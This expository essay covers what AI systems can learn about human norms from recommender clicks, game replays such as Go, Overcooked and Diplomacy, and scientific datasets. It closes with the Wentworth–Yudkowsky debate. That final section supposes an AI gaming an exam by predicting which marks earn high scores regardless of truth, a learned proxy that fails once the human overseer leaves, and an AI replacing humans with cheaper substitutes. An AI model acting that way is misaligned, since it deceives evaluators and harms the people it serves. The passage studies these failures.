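Time pressure can widen the gap between people's choices and their considered wishes. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, asked 981 people to choose four films from recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly gave each recommendation a name that suggested the stranger's race and gender, so the names carried no information about the films. One group had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while the other had 15 minutes and a calmer clock.

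Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone of their own group, a difference that could be due to chance. Among hurried participants, who chose other films about 18% of the time, the difference was 3.1 points. A recommender trained on the hurried choices ranked films from a person's own group 2.7 places higher than the rest, compared with about one place for a recommender trained on the unhurried choices.

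A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports this less clearly. Neither the hurried nor the unhurried choices showed a statistically significant bias, and the estimated bias was slightly larger for unhurried participants. But the recommenders ranked the participants' own group higher, by 3.3 places after hurried choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that a recommender averages over many similar choices, so a faint bias that is hard to detect in individual clicks can become a consistent difference in rank. With so little data, the recommenders may also have turned some chance differences into differences in rank.

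They looked for the same pattern on Facebook, where people scroll through friends' posts quickly but think for longer about whom to add as a friend. Among 662 American users, the News Feed ranked posts from friends of the user's own race 1.2 places higher than posts from other friends that the user had said they wanted to see just as much. The list of suggested friends had no such detectable bias. A study of 200 people in India comparing Hindus and Muslims had similar results. The two Facebook algorithms differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence about haste than the film experiment, but it comes from a real platform.

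A biased ranking can also affect the next round of data. In a smaller group of American users, Agan and colleagues found that people of the user's own race had written 45% of the posts users said they wanted most, 51% of the posts that came first in their feeds and 60% of the posts they had recently reacted to. A recommender trained on those reactions would learn a stronger preference for same-race posts than the users had expressed.

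In Milli and colleagues' simulation, people who had time to think still asked for more from their own political side, so haste does not explain every such preference. They may be biased, but a platform that removed this preference would be overruling their stated wishes rather than correcting an accidental tap.

### Repairing the signal

Instead of relying on clicks, platforms can ask users what they think of their feeds, check whether they come back the next month, and provide buttons for rejecting unwanted posts.

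Surveys address the problem most directly, but they produce far less data than clicks do. Agan and colleagues propose using a small survey to correct a large clickstream. Suppose people click on 30% of celebrity gossip but say they wanted only 12% of it, and click on 20% of science videos but say they wanted 22% of them. The platform can subtract 18 percentage points from its predictions for gossip and add 2 for science, including for users who never took the survey. Without a survey, it could compare a fairly automatic action, such as lingering, with a more deliberate one, such as writing a comment, and estimate what people would do with still more thought. Both methods assume that the more deliberate response is closer to what people want. Survey answers can also be inaccurate if people say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

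Long-term retention reveals some failures, since dissatisfied users may leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform with lengthening sessions but fewer visitors would have good reason to suspect that its content was too moreish. But people will return even if a visit is only slightly better than the alternative, and the user in the third row of the table above still comes back for a satisfaction of 0.2. Twitter's algorithm left readers a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave them happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for retention.

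Design changes can also reveal impulsive use. If an app inserts a suggested break and many people leave at once, they were probably staying out of impulse. If autoplay increases viewing of gossip much more than of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues propose these ways of interpreting data but did not test them on users.

Explicit controls are already part of X's ranking. Four of the 15 actions in its 2026 notes are negative: marking a post as "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. A high probability of muting, blocking or reporting lowers a post's score. The list contains no survey answers and no prediction of whether the user will still be there next month. The notes describe the design but don't measure whether it makes people more satisfied. The Twitter experiment dates from 2023, before X adopted its current model, so it doesn't show how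 today's feed would perform. Agan (2025), in *Automating Automaticity*, registered further online experiments on haste in July 2025.

### Reports, blocks and downvotes

Clicks and viewing times are mostly evidence of what people want to watch. A person may watch a video of a street fight twice and still think that nobody should have posted it. If they then report it, the same row of data contains a long playing time and a report. X's formula adds expected viewing and expected reports together, with a negative weight on reports, so enough expected viewing could outweigh the reports. According to X's notes, the negative weights are meant to push down content that the user would probably dislike, which treats a report as strong distaste.

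Reports, blocks and downvotes are reactions to what somebody else did, and they differ in how much they reveal about norms. Someone may block a former partner who has broken no rule, or mute a friend who posts too much about golf. A downvote can mean that a comment was rude, off topic or wrong. A report is better evidence because the person making it is asking a third party to step in, and people don't usually expect a company to remove a post just because it is dull. But political opponents can also report a post to silence its author. A learner would have more reason to infer a norm if people who otherwise enjoy similar posts, or who agree with the author, reported it too.

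The log contains the least evidence of the rules that people or platforms uphold most successfully, as with the rule against driving on the pavement. X runs a separate filter for spam, violence and gore. A post that this filter removes before anyone sees it gets no clicks or reports, so a recommender trained on the remaining rows would have no examples of people objecting to it. The rule is in the filter, because someone at the company decided what it should remove.

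Asking people what they want to see doesn't establish what they think is right, either. Readers can be like Sen's guest, who wanted the apple but thought she ought to leave it. Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which American adults said that social media platforms amplify hostile content and should not. Yet when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what their participants wanted to see, attacks on the other side stayed in the feed.

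## Game replays

A replay is a record of a game, either as a list of moves or as a video of the screen. Unlike clicks on videos, which leave unclear what the viewer wanted, games have rules that define winning, so nobody needs replays to learn that checkmate wins at chess. Replays instead show how people play: their style, their mistakes, the conventions they use to coordinate and their idea of fair play.

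Players can also want things that the rules don't reward. In the video game *Overcooked*, players cook and serve soup together. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes, although onion soup would score better. An AI partner that had learned to score points added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. Similarly, a father who wants his daughter to enjoy chess may leave his queen where she can take it.

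Games also make it easy to measure what human records contribute. A computer can play every side of a game and use the rules to work out who won, so researchers can train one system with human replays and another without them.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, first learned from records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how one neural network learned to predict the moves of expert Go players and then improved by playing against itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. A search program used both networks to look ahead, concentrating on the moves the first network rated as likely. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

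Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random moves and played against itself. In each position, a search looked ahead using the network's estimates and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network towards the search's moves and the actual winner of each game, which made the next round of searching stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had used human data and had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that the new method was more powerful because human knowledge no longer limited it.

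The score of 100–0 exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. Two of the changes each added about 600 Elo points, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Training on human games was therefore unnecessary for winning, though it was still better for predicting what a person would play.

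AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences of moves that Go players use in the corners of the board. It had no access to human games, so these sequences are at least partly a consequence of the rules and not only a human tradition. Later in training, it switched to previously unknown variations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

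### Predicting human mistakes

A chess program that plays better than any person is not very good at predicting what a particular person will do. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), by Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues, presents Maia, a program built for that purpose. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Maia is a modified version of DeepMind's chess program that learned from human games. It predicts human moves more accurately than existing chess engines, and researchers can set it to a particular level of skill. The researchers also trained it to predict when a player is about to make a serious mistake. A successor, *Maia-2* (2024), covers different levels of skill with one model.

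Chess avoids much of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found in telling people's wants apart from their mistakes. A researcher can assume that both players want to win and treat every move that lowers a player's chances as a mistake. That is still a normative assumption, and it would misclassify the father who gave away his queen. But it is probably right for most games between strangers, and researchers can make such a safe guess about few driving logs or clickstreams. Chess players also have ratings, so the records come with a measure of skill.

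Maia's mistakes are part of what makes it an accurate model of human play. If beginners often overlook a threat from a bishop, a model of beginners should overlook it about as often. This could make Maia a good practice partner, but an ordinary chess engine would be better for finding the best move.

### Cooking with a stranger

Go and chess are competitive, so a program that assumes its opponent will play perfectly loses nothing when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the same assumption can lower the team's score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an AI player picks the option that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 when the human plays badly. In the cooperative game, it picks the option that would give the team 8 points if the human played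 perfectly, but the human doesn't and the team gets 1.

They tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, pour it into a dish and serve it, and each soup earns both cooks 20 points. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing, with about 16 usable games for each of five kitchen layouts. They used half of the recordings for each kitchen to train a simple imitation of a human cook. They then trained three kinds of AI cook:

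- one that practised with a copy of itself
- one that practised with a group of other AI cooks
- one that practised mainly with the imitation human.

The first two kinds of AI cook did very well with partners like themselves. When Carroll and colleagues paired them with a second imitation human, built from the other half of the recordings, they struggled to do as well as a plain imitator. The cook that had practised with the first imitation human did much better.

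Sixty people recruited online then played all five layouts, each with only one kind of AI partner. The cook that had practised with the imitation human outscored the other two in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the real people narrowed the gap by learning their partner's habits and working around them.

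One of those habits led to collisions in a ring-shaped kitchen, where two cooks walking in opposite directions block each other. The cooks that had practised only with AI partners usually played as if everyone went the same way round for a given task. People followed no such rule, so the AI cook and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. The cook that had practised with the imitation human often adapted its route to the person's when carrying onions.

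The advantage may have come from more varied practice rather than from human data as such. An imitation human behaves more erratically than a copy of an AI cook, so practising with one might have prepared the AI cook for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because practising with a varied group of AI cooks didn't solve the problem, but their groups may not have been varied enough. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, an agent designed to cope with many conventions, in the same ring-shaped kitchen. People scored slightly higher with CoMeDi than with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Experience with many ways of coordinating may therefore replace some human data, at least in a small kitchen.

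### Diplomacy without messages

The board game Diplomacy is a much larger test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. They need each other's help to make progress, and an order to support another player's attack works only if it exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages, so they have to communicate through their moves.

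*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. DORA averaged 78% against leading human players in a two-player version, after a correction to reduce the effect of luck. In the seven-player game, where equally good players would average 14.3% each, the researchers placed single agents among six copies of another agent. One of the agents was SearchBot, which had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead.

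| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did far worse when it was the outsider, so the first row alone doesn't show that DORA was a weak player. The two DORAs had the same rules and training method but still played badly with each other, apparently because their self-play had settled on different conventions. There seem to be many workable ways to play Diplomacy, and people use only some of them. The rules don't specify which ones, so an agent needs information about people to find out.

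Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, supplied that information from human replays. Their agent, Diplodocus, chooses its orders in four steps:

1. Before any self-play, a network learns from human games how likely a person is to give each set of orders. This is the human policy, τ.
2. On each turn, another network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for every player, and a third estimates the scores that would follow.
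3. The program simulates the turn many times. After each round, every simulated player shifts towards orders that would have scored well, but pays a penalty for straying from τ.
4. Diplodocus gives its own orders using the same calculation, with a very small penalty.

Each simulated player tries to maximise this quantity:

utility = expected score − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, or the probability of each set of orders. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from the human policy. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as π favours orders that people rarely give. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. After enough rounds, the probabilities approach a simple form:

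P(orders) ∝ τ(orders) × exp(expected score ÷ λ)

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ, except that it also multiplies each option's weight by how often people choose that option. For example, people in a certain position might leave a weak ally alone 90% of the time and attack him 10% of the time, even though attacking would raise the expected score by 2 percentage points.

| λ | Probability of attacking the ally |
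|---|---|
| Very large | 10%, as people do |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

Diplodocus draws λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1 when it predicts the other players, because some people play more habitually than others. It uses 0.0001 for its own orders on every turn except the first. At that value, it would almost certainly attack the ally in this example, whatever people usually do. The human policy therefore affects Diplodocus's own orders much less than its predictions about the other players. Human habits still influence which orders it considers, because they affected the self-play that trained its networks.

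Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, one of which stayed closer to human play during training. They also tested DORA and BRBot, an agent that had learned the best response to an imitation of human players. Sixty-two people took part in a 200-game tournament, with six of them and one unidentified agent in each game.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among the 43 participants with at least five games |
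|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, closer to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, less close | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the results are good evidence that Diplodocus did better than DORA in games with people, but they don't establish that it did better than BRBot or the best human players. Bakhtin and colleagues also note that methods without human data have had some success in simple cooperative games but have not matched people in large ones.

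One agent started with networks trained on human games, then improved by self-play with no penalty for departing from human play. It became worse at predicting human moves as training continued. The version of Diplodocus that stayed closer to human play improved its score while continuing to predict people well. In this case, the human influence lasted only because later training maintained it.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. Each most wanted to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus, but they disagreed about which of the two. One wrote that DORA did not seem to account for people's vindictiveness, and another that it attacked too many players without considering that they would turn against it. One expert praised the more human-like Diplodocus for letting weak allies survive when it could easily have taken their supply centres, but another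 thought it was "very much in it for itself".

### Learning from thousands of hours of play

Newer systems learn from recordings of many different games. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, needs a score that a program can read from the game, so researchers usually apply it to one game at a time, as *Pixels to Play* (2025) explains. The resulting agents can be superhuman, but their style of play is often noticeably different from people's. Imitation needs only recordings of what players saw and did.

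Online gameplay videos usually show the screen but not the buttons the player pressed. *Pixels to Play* describes how an earlier project handled this for *Minecraft*. Researchers trained a model on recordings with known button presses to infer which press had caused each change on the screen, then used it to label a much larger collection of videos. Button presses are easier to label than pilots' actions in a cockpit because the same button usually has a similar effect each time. However, a press with no visible effect would still go unnoticed.

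*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracted players' actions from 40,000 hours of public videos covering more than 1,000 games, and trained a model to imitate them. On games not in its training data, the model's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch, so some of what people do with a controller evidently carries over from one game to another.

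*Game-TARS* (2025) reports that another general model improved as it trained on more recorded play, including play from other kinds of games. On most of the unfamiliar games in one test, the model came close to or beat the best score among at least four first-time human players. These results measure success at tasks, and a model could score well without learning to wait for a slower teammate or share supplies.

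### Conventions, betrayal and fair play

The *Overcooked* and Diplomacy experiments support the claim that human records can teach conventions that are hard to work out from the rules. But a convention is not necessarily a norm. A cook who expects a partner to go clockwise has a selfish reason to do the same, and may not think it would be wrong to go the other way. Learning which way people walk is useful to an agent, but it teaches the agent very little about what people think they owe each other.

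Sparing a weak ally in Diplomacy looks more like following a norm, because it means giving up supply centres, but the player may expect the ally to be useful later, or expect that other players would take revenge if he attacked. Similarly, a betrayed player who ruins his own chances of winning to punish the traitor may think that betrayal is wrong, or he may have calculated that a reputation for revenge will protect him for the rest of the game.

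Replays also contain plenty of betrayal. Only one player can win a game of Diplomacy outright, so attacking an ally at the right moment is good play. Players call this a "stab", and a system that imitated them would learn to stab in roughly the same circumstances. Diplomacy players accept stabbing as part of the game, but most people would object if a colleague did the same at work, and the orders in a replay don't record that difference.

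Some players treat others in ways that even the gaming community condemns, such as shooting their own teammates, blocking doorways or repeatedly attacking beginners. A model trained to predict the next button press would learn these actions too, unless someone removed them from the data. Ordinary play can also be misleading. In a crime game, a player may drive through a crowd of pedestrians because nobody gets hurt, and the steering data might resemble a real driver's. A model that used this recording to estimate how much people care about pedestrians would be badly wrong.

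Fair play can also depend on what happens outside the game. The organisers of the Diplomacy tournament worried that players might cheat by secretly working together, so they paid everyone by the hour instead of by results. Two players who formed an alliance through their moves would be playing as intended, but two who gave exactly the same orders after agreeing by phone to help each other would be cheating.

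## Weather, astronomical and seismic measurements

Weather, astronomical and seismic measurements record phenomena that people don't decide, unlike the moves in a game replay. Human norms could still enter the data when people place instruments, discard readings, fill gaps or attach labels.

### From barometer to weather map

Many AI weather models learn from ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes ERA5 by feeding old observations through a modern forecasting model, a method meteorologists call reanalysis. According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), ERA5 has become a key training dataset around the world.

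Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, describe the procedure. The model first makes a short forecast. A program then compares the forecast with the observations from a 12-hour period and looks for the state of the atmosphere that best fits both. For a single pressure value, it would minimise this quantity:

cost = (estimate − forecast)² ÷ (2 × forecast error²) + (observation − estimate)² ÷ (2 × instrument error²)

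Suppose the forecast is 998.0 millibars with a typical error of 1, and a barometer reads 996.5 with a typical error of 0.5. The best estimate is 996.8, four fifths of the way from the forecast to the barometer reading. If meteorologists had considered the barometer no more reliable than the forecast, the estimate would have been 997.25. The estimate therefore depends on their judgement of the barometer's reliability as well as on the actual pressure.

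People also decide which readings to ignore. ECMWF keeps a blacklist of unreliable data, such as readings from pressure sensors that have stuck at one value. Software rejects other readings because they are too far from the forecast, although the cause can be a freak storm rather than a broken thermometer. Some instruments are slightly wrong but still useful. At cruising height, aircraft report temperatures about 0.2 degrees too high on average, so ERA5 estimates a separate correction for each type of aircraft.

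Filling the gaps is by far the largest job. The public version of ERA5 gives the temperature every hour at about a million points on each of 37 levels of the atmosphere, or some 920 million temperatures a day. The system took in about 750,000 observations of all kinds a day in 1979, and about 24 million a day by January 2019. The forecasting model calculated most of the numbers in the file from other readings and the laws of physics. In the 1950s observations were especially sparse in the Southern Hemisphere, but the finished maps cover it as completely as they cover Europe.

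In *A Vast Machine* (2010), a history of climate data, Paul Edwards argues that global data have always depended on models of some kind, because readings taken by different people with different instruments cannot simply be combined. For example, sailors used to measure sea temperature by hauling up a bucket of water, which cooled a little on deck. Later ships measured the water entering the engine room, which was slightly warmer. A learner that took both records at face value would mistake the change in method for a warming of the oceans.

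An ERA5 temperature therefore depends partly on people's decisions. But people make those decisions to get as close as possible to the actual temperature, so what they contribute is mostly error. ERA5's temperatures in the stratosphere, the layer above most of the weather, jump on 1 January 2000 because ECMWF switched to a different estimate of the forecast's typical errors. A learner might well notice the jump and could infer that something about the data changed at New Year, but it could infer hardly anything about the people who changed it. Corrections can remove even this evidence. ECMWF explains in its online notes on ERA5 that potentially incorrect snow observations got into the provisional data, and that the final version overwrites the provisional one after two or three months.

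### From starlight to a picture of a galaxy

Astronomers have less control over what they measure, since they cannot move closer to a galaxy. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a galaxy's light becomes data. The light crosses space and, for telescopes on the ground, the Earth's atmosphere. The telescope records a distorted and incomplete version of it, software corrects what it can, and another program may then estimate the galaxy's properties for a catalogue. Each step loses information, and two surveys of the same galaxy lose different information.

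Researchers make further decisions when they prepare the images for an AI model. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used images from the Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a camera on the 8.2-metre Subaru telescope, and from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST). HSC photographs the sky through five colour filters, but most of the AI models were designed for ordinary photographs with red, green and blue channels, so the researchers kept three filters. For JWST, they put three kinds of infrared light, which humans cannot see, into the same channels. To get reliable labels, they chose 45,000 galaxies whose signal was more than 25 times the noise in both telescopes, which excluded the faintest ones.

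They also adjusted the brightness of images for some of their tests:

brightness in the image = arcsinh(20 × b) ÷ arcsinh(20)

Here b is the measured brightness, on a scale from 0 for a dark reference level to 1 for a bright one, and arcsinh compresses large numbers much more than small ones. A spot with b = 0.1 appears in the image at 0.39, so a model can detect a galaxy's faint outskirts as well as its bright centre. Although the amount of light that arrived was natural, the researchers chose the number 20 used to scale it.

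A program estimated each galaxy's mass, distance and rate of star formation by comparing the galaxy's light with templates, so these labels were not direct measurements either.

Other astronomical labels come from people. In 2007 a group of astronomers launched Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers looked at pictures of nearly 900,000 galaxies and recorded each one's shape and, for spirals, which way it turned. The volunteers found more anticlockwise spirals than clockwise ones, which would have been a remarkable discovery about the universe. But when the astronomers showed them mirror images of some galaxies, the volunteers still labelled more of them anticlockwise, so the excess came from the volunteers or the website rather than the galaxies.

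The volunteers' clicks are a record of behaviour attached to natural measurements, so the combined file is mixed data. A model that learned to predict the clicks would also learn the volunteers' bias, but that bias is in how people see spirals and isn't evidence of what they want from one another.

### Marking an earthquake

A seismometer records the movement of the ground, often in three directions and 100 times a second. In 2019, Mousavi and colleagues published the Stanford Earthquake Dataset, a widely used archive of about 1.2 million such recordings, each a minute long. Most show earthquakes, and the rest contain only background noise.

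An earthquake's primary (P) waves travel faster than its secondary (S) waves, so the time between their arrivals gives the distance to the earthquake. An analyst marks the point on the trace where each wave seems to begin. The trace may already be jittery before a wave arrives, so the recorded time depends on the analyst's judgement as well as on the rock the wave travelled through. If P waves travel at 6 kilometres a second and S waves at 3.5, each second between the marks corresponds to about 8.4 kilometres. Two analysts who place the S mark a fifth of a second apart would therefore disagree about the distance by 1.7 kilometres.

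The word "noise" also reflects a decision. Someone studying earthquakes treats vibrations from wind, ocean waves and passing lorries as noise, but someone else might want to study the lorries. The data also depend on where the instruments are. Networks are usually densest where earthquakes threaten many people and a government can afford seismometers, so a small earthquake under California is much more likely to be labelled than a similar one under the Southern Ocean.

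### Norms of inquiry

The decisions behind these datasets follow norms. Scientists expect one another to calibrate their instruments, think they ought to, and criticise those who don't, which is enough for a norm in Bicchieri's sense. But these are norms of inquiry, about how to find things out, rather than social norms about how people should treat one another, such as giving way to a pedestrian or leaving the last apple.

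| Decision | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| ECMWF excludes winds measured ten metres above land | Accuracy |
| ECMWF leaves some observations uncorrected as a fixed reference for the rest | Calibration |
| Borrell and colleagues crop images from different telescopes to the same patch of sky | Comparability |
| ECMWF repaired false summer sea ice in the Baltic in its main data but not in its uncertainty estimates, because of the cost | Priorities |

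A reading can be inaccurate without anyone breaking the social norm of honesty, though accuracy and honesty may seem close. Inventing a reading wrongs the people who rely on it, but a stuck sensor is only bad luck. If ECMWF discovered both problems, it could exclude both sets of readings, and the finished maps would not show that one set had been invented.

Concern for other people plays a more direct part when scientists decide how much evidence is enough. In "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that the amount needed depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a city's earthquake alarm sounds whenever the estimated chance of dangerous shaking exceeds 1%. That threshold makes sense if a missed earthquake is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a judgement about people's lives and their tolerance for false alarms.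 But the threshold is part of the alarm's settings, so a learner that received only the seismometer readings would not have access to it.

Priorities about money and attention are easier to detect. A learner with access to the original observations could see that people measured some regions much more thoroughly than others. It would have trouble explaining why, since a region with few weather stations may be poor, at war or mostly ocean. The finished ERA5 maps fill in the gaps, which removes most of this evidence. ECMWF cites a study that conservatively put ERA5's additional value to society at more than €1 billion a year, so people evidently want good weather records. A system trained only on ERA5 would lack this information, which appears in a newsletter.

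### What the resulting models produce

Models trained on these datasets output more measurements or estimates of physical quantities. ECMWF's AI forecasting system, AIFS, entered regular service in 2025. It takes the recent state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast further ahead.

Its developers have also trained a version without reanalysis. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes this version, AIFS-DOP, which learned directly from observations. In one working day, it reconstructed the weather from 1981 to 2022 at six-hour intervals, in much less detail than ERA5. It reproduced storm tracks, El Niño and the effects of volcanic eruptions, but made hurricanes too weak and the air at the poles too humid. Its output showed the expected relationships between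 wind, pressure patterns and the Earth's rotation, so it had learned something about how the atmosphere works. ECMWF still intends its conventional reanalyses to remain the main source of training data. ERA5's successor, ERA6, will have more than twice the horizontal resolution, and its first data should appear in late 2027.

Seismology models often imitate human analysts. PhaseNet, which Zhu and Beroza introduced in 2018, learned from the times that analysts in Northern California had marked when they judged that a wave had arrived. For every hundredth of a second, it estimates the probability that a P wave is arriving, that an S wave is arriving, or that neither is. Its developers turned each marked time into a narrow bell curve to allow for small errors. Newer models such as SeisLM, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, first train on unlabelled recordings and use analysts' arrival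 times only afterwards.

Astronomy models can predict missing parts of an image or estimate a galaxy's properties. Borrell and colleagues used linear probes to find out what such models represent internally. A linear probe is a simple formula for calculating a property, such as a galaxy's mass, from the numbers inside a model while it processes an image. If a formula this simple works, the model must already have organised much of the relevant information.

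Across eleven families of models, larger models generally contained more information about a galaxy's mass, distance and star formation, even though only one family had trained mainly on images of galaxies. The probes also showed a slight tendency for heavier galaxies to have lower rates of star formation for their mass, as astronomers would expect. Some of the models therefore seem to have represented real features of galaxies after training mainly on photographs of everyday things.

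### A learner that had seen nothing else

A learner far more powerful than any of these, trained on every weather, astronomical and seismic measurement ever made and nothing else, could probably work out that somebody had taken the measurements. Instruments appear suddenly and cluster on certain coasts, and their readings are rounded to two decimal places, which suggests a species that counts in tens. Seismometers also pick up some human activity.

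The learner might get further by reasoning. With enough physics, it could work out some chemistry, guess that living things evolve, and suppose that animals living in groups need rules. It could then expect people to have norms before it had observed any people. But it wouldn't know which norms they have, just as someone can know that drivers need to keep to one side of the road without knowing which side. Two copies of DORA, the Diplomacy agent, learned from the same rules but settled on different conventions, and the laws of physics constrain people much less than the rules of Diplomacy constrain its players.

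Intelligence would not make up for the missing data. Suppose the learner is choosing between two possible histories, one in which most people keep their promises to strangers and one in which most people break them. If both histories would have produced the same barometer readings, the readings won't help it choose. In practice the records might differ slightly, because a society without trust would perhaps run fewer weather stations. Even then, the learner would have to distinguish lack of trust from all the other reasons for having few stations.

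The data's coarse resolution makes this worse. ERA5's model divides the world into cells about 31 kilometres across, each several times the area of Jena. Everything Jena's residents did in a given hour, including keeping or breaking promises, corresponds to one temperature at each height. A model can learn to predict that temperature extremely well without the concept of a promise.

Even a correct guess about human norms would not give the learner a reason to follow them, because a prediction does not include a goal.

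### A mind made of quantum physics

A well-known online exchange concerns a more extreme version of this learner. It began with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024), in which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to explain why he is more optimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Wentworth looked for one difference in belief that would account for most of their disagreement. His best guess was that they differ over the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful.

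Wentworth thinks the hypothesis is probably true, but gives Yudkowsky's side a 10 to 20% chance of being right. He expects disaster if the hypothesis fails badly. For instance, a powerful AI with the goal of keeping humans around might replace us with something that fits its own concept of a human but needs fewer resources.

Wentworth illustrated the problem with an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. The model includes people, because it simulates every particle in them, but the AI never reasons with concepts such as "person" or "want". Anyone giving it an instruction would have to translate that instruction into a description of quantum fields. Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to build such a system. He meant it to show that an AI could be highly capable, and could even deal with people, without thinking in human terms.

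A commenter objected that an AI this capable could surely adopt human concepts when it needed them, as a physicist can solve a school mechanics problem without using relativity. Wentworth, partly playing devil's advocate, asked why it would bother when it could simulate the effect of every sound its loudspeaker might make and choose the one with the best result. He added that it could pass an exam by predicting which marks on the paper would lead the examiner to give a high score, without considering whether an answer was true.

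The commenter then asked why the AI's concepts should matter if it behaved just as well. Wentworth answered that "well" depends on the goal, and the AI would understand the goal in its own terms. Someone might ask it to improve a company in ways they would accept after long thought. Its concepts of "company" and "accept" could match ours in every familiar case but differ in an unfamiliar one.

Another participant argued that the danger arises when the person is no longer there. While somebody is present to approve or object, the AI can predict what that person will actually do. Without them, it has to rely on whatever substitute it learned in training. Suppose its developers train it to predict a philosopher's spoken judgements. It might learn to model what the philosopher thinks, or it might learn to predict vibrations in the air of the philosopher's study. Both methods give the same answers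 while the philosopher is talking. Once the philosopher has gone home, an AI using the second method would base its moral judgements on whatever other sounds are in the room, such as noise from the radiator.

Developers normally check for such failures by testing a model on data it hasn't seen. That would help if the test data included recordings from an empty study, but both methods would pass if every test recording also came from a room with a philosopher in it.

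Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than the position Wentworth had attributed to him. He would not be surprised if an AI had a recognisable concept of electrons, because electrons are part of the natural world that it has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts related to actions, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one example, because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. He also considers human values heavily reflective. If he is right, a model of the physical world could match ours on almost everything in a physics textbook and still lack the concepts that matter most for treating people well.

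Wentworth returned to the example about a year and a half later. He wrote that an AI that predicts people might well need the concept of what they find easy to understand, but he wouldn't expect it to use that concept in its own thinking as a person does. Another participant made a similar point about values. People pursue goals, so representing those goals is an efficient way to predict them. A good predictor of people would therefore probably contain a fairly explicit model of what they want, but it need not want the same things itself.

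It is also doubtful that such a model would have one correct description of human values. A commenter compared people to a thermostat, which can be described as wanting its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at the right temperature. Its behaviour fits all three descriptions, and simulating every particle of it would not remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity in human behaviour.

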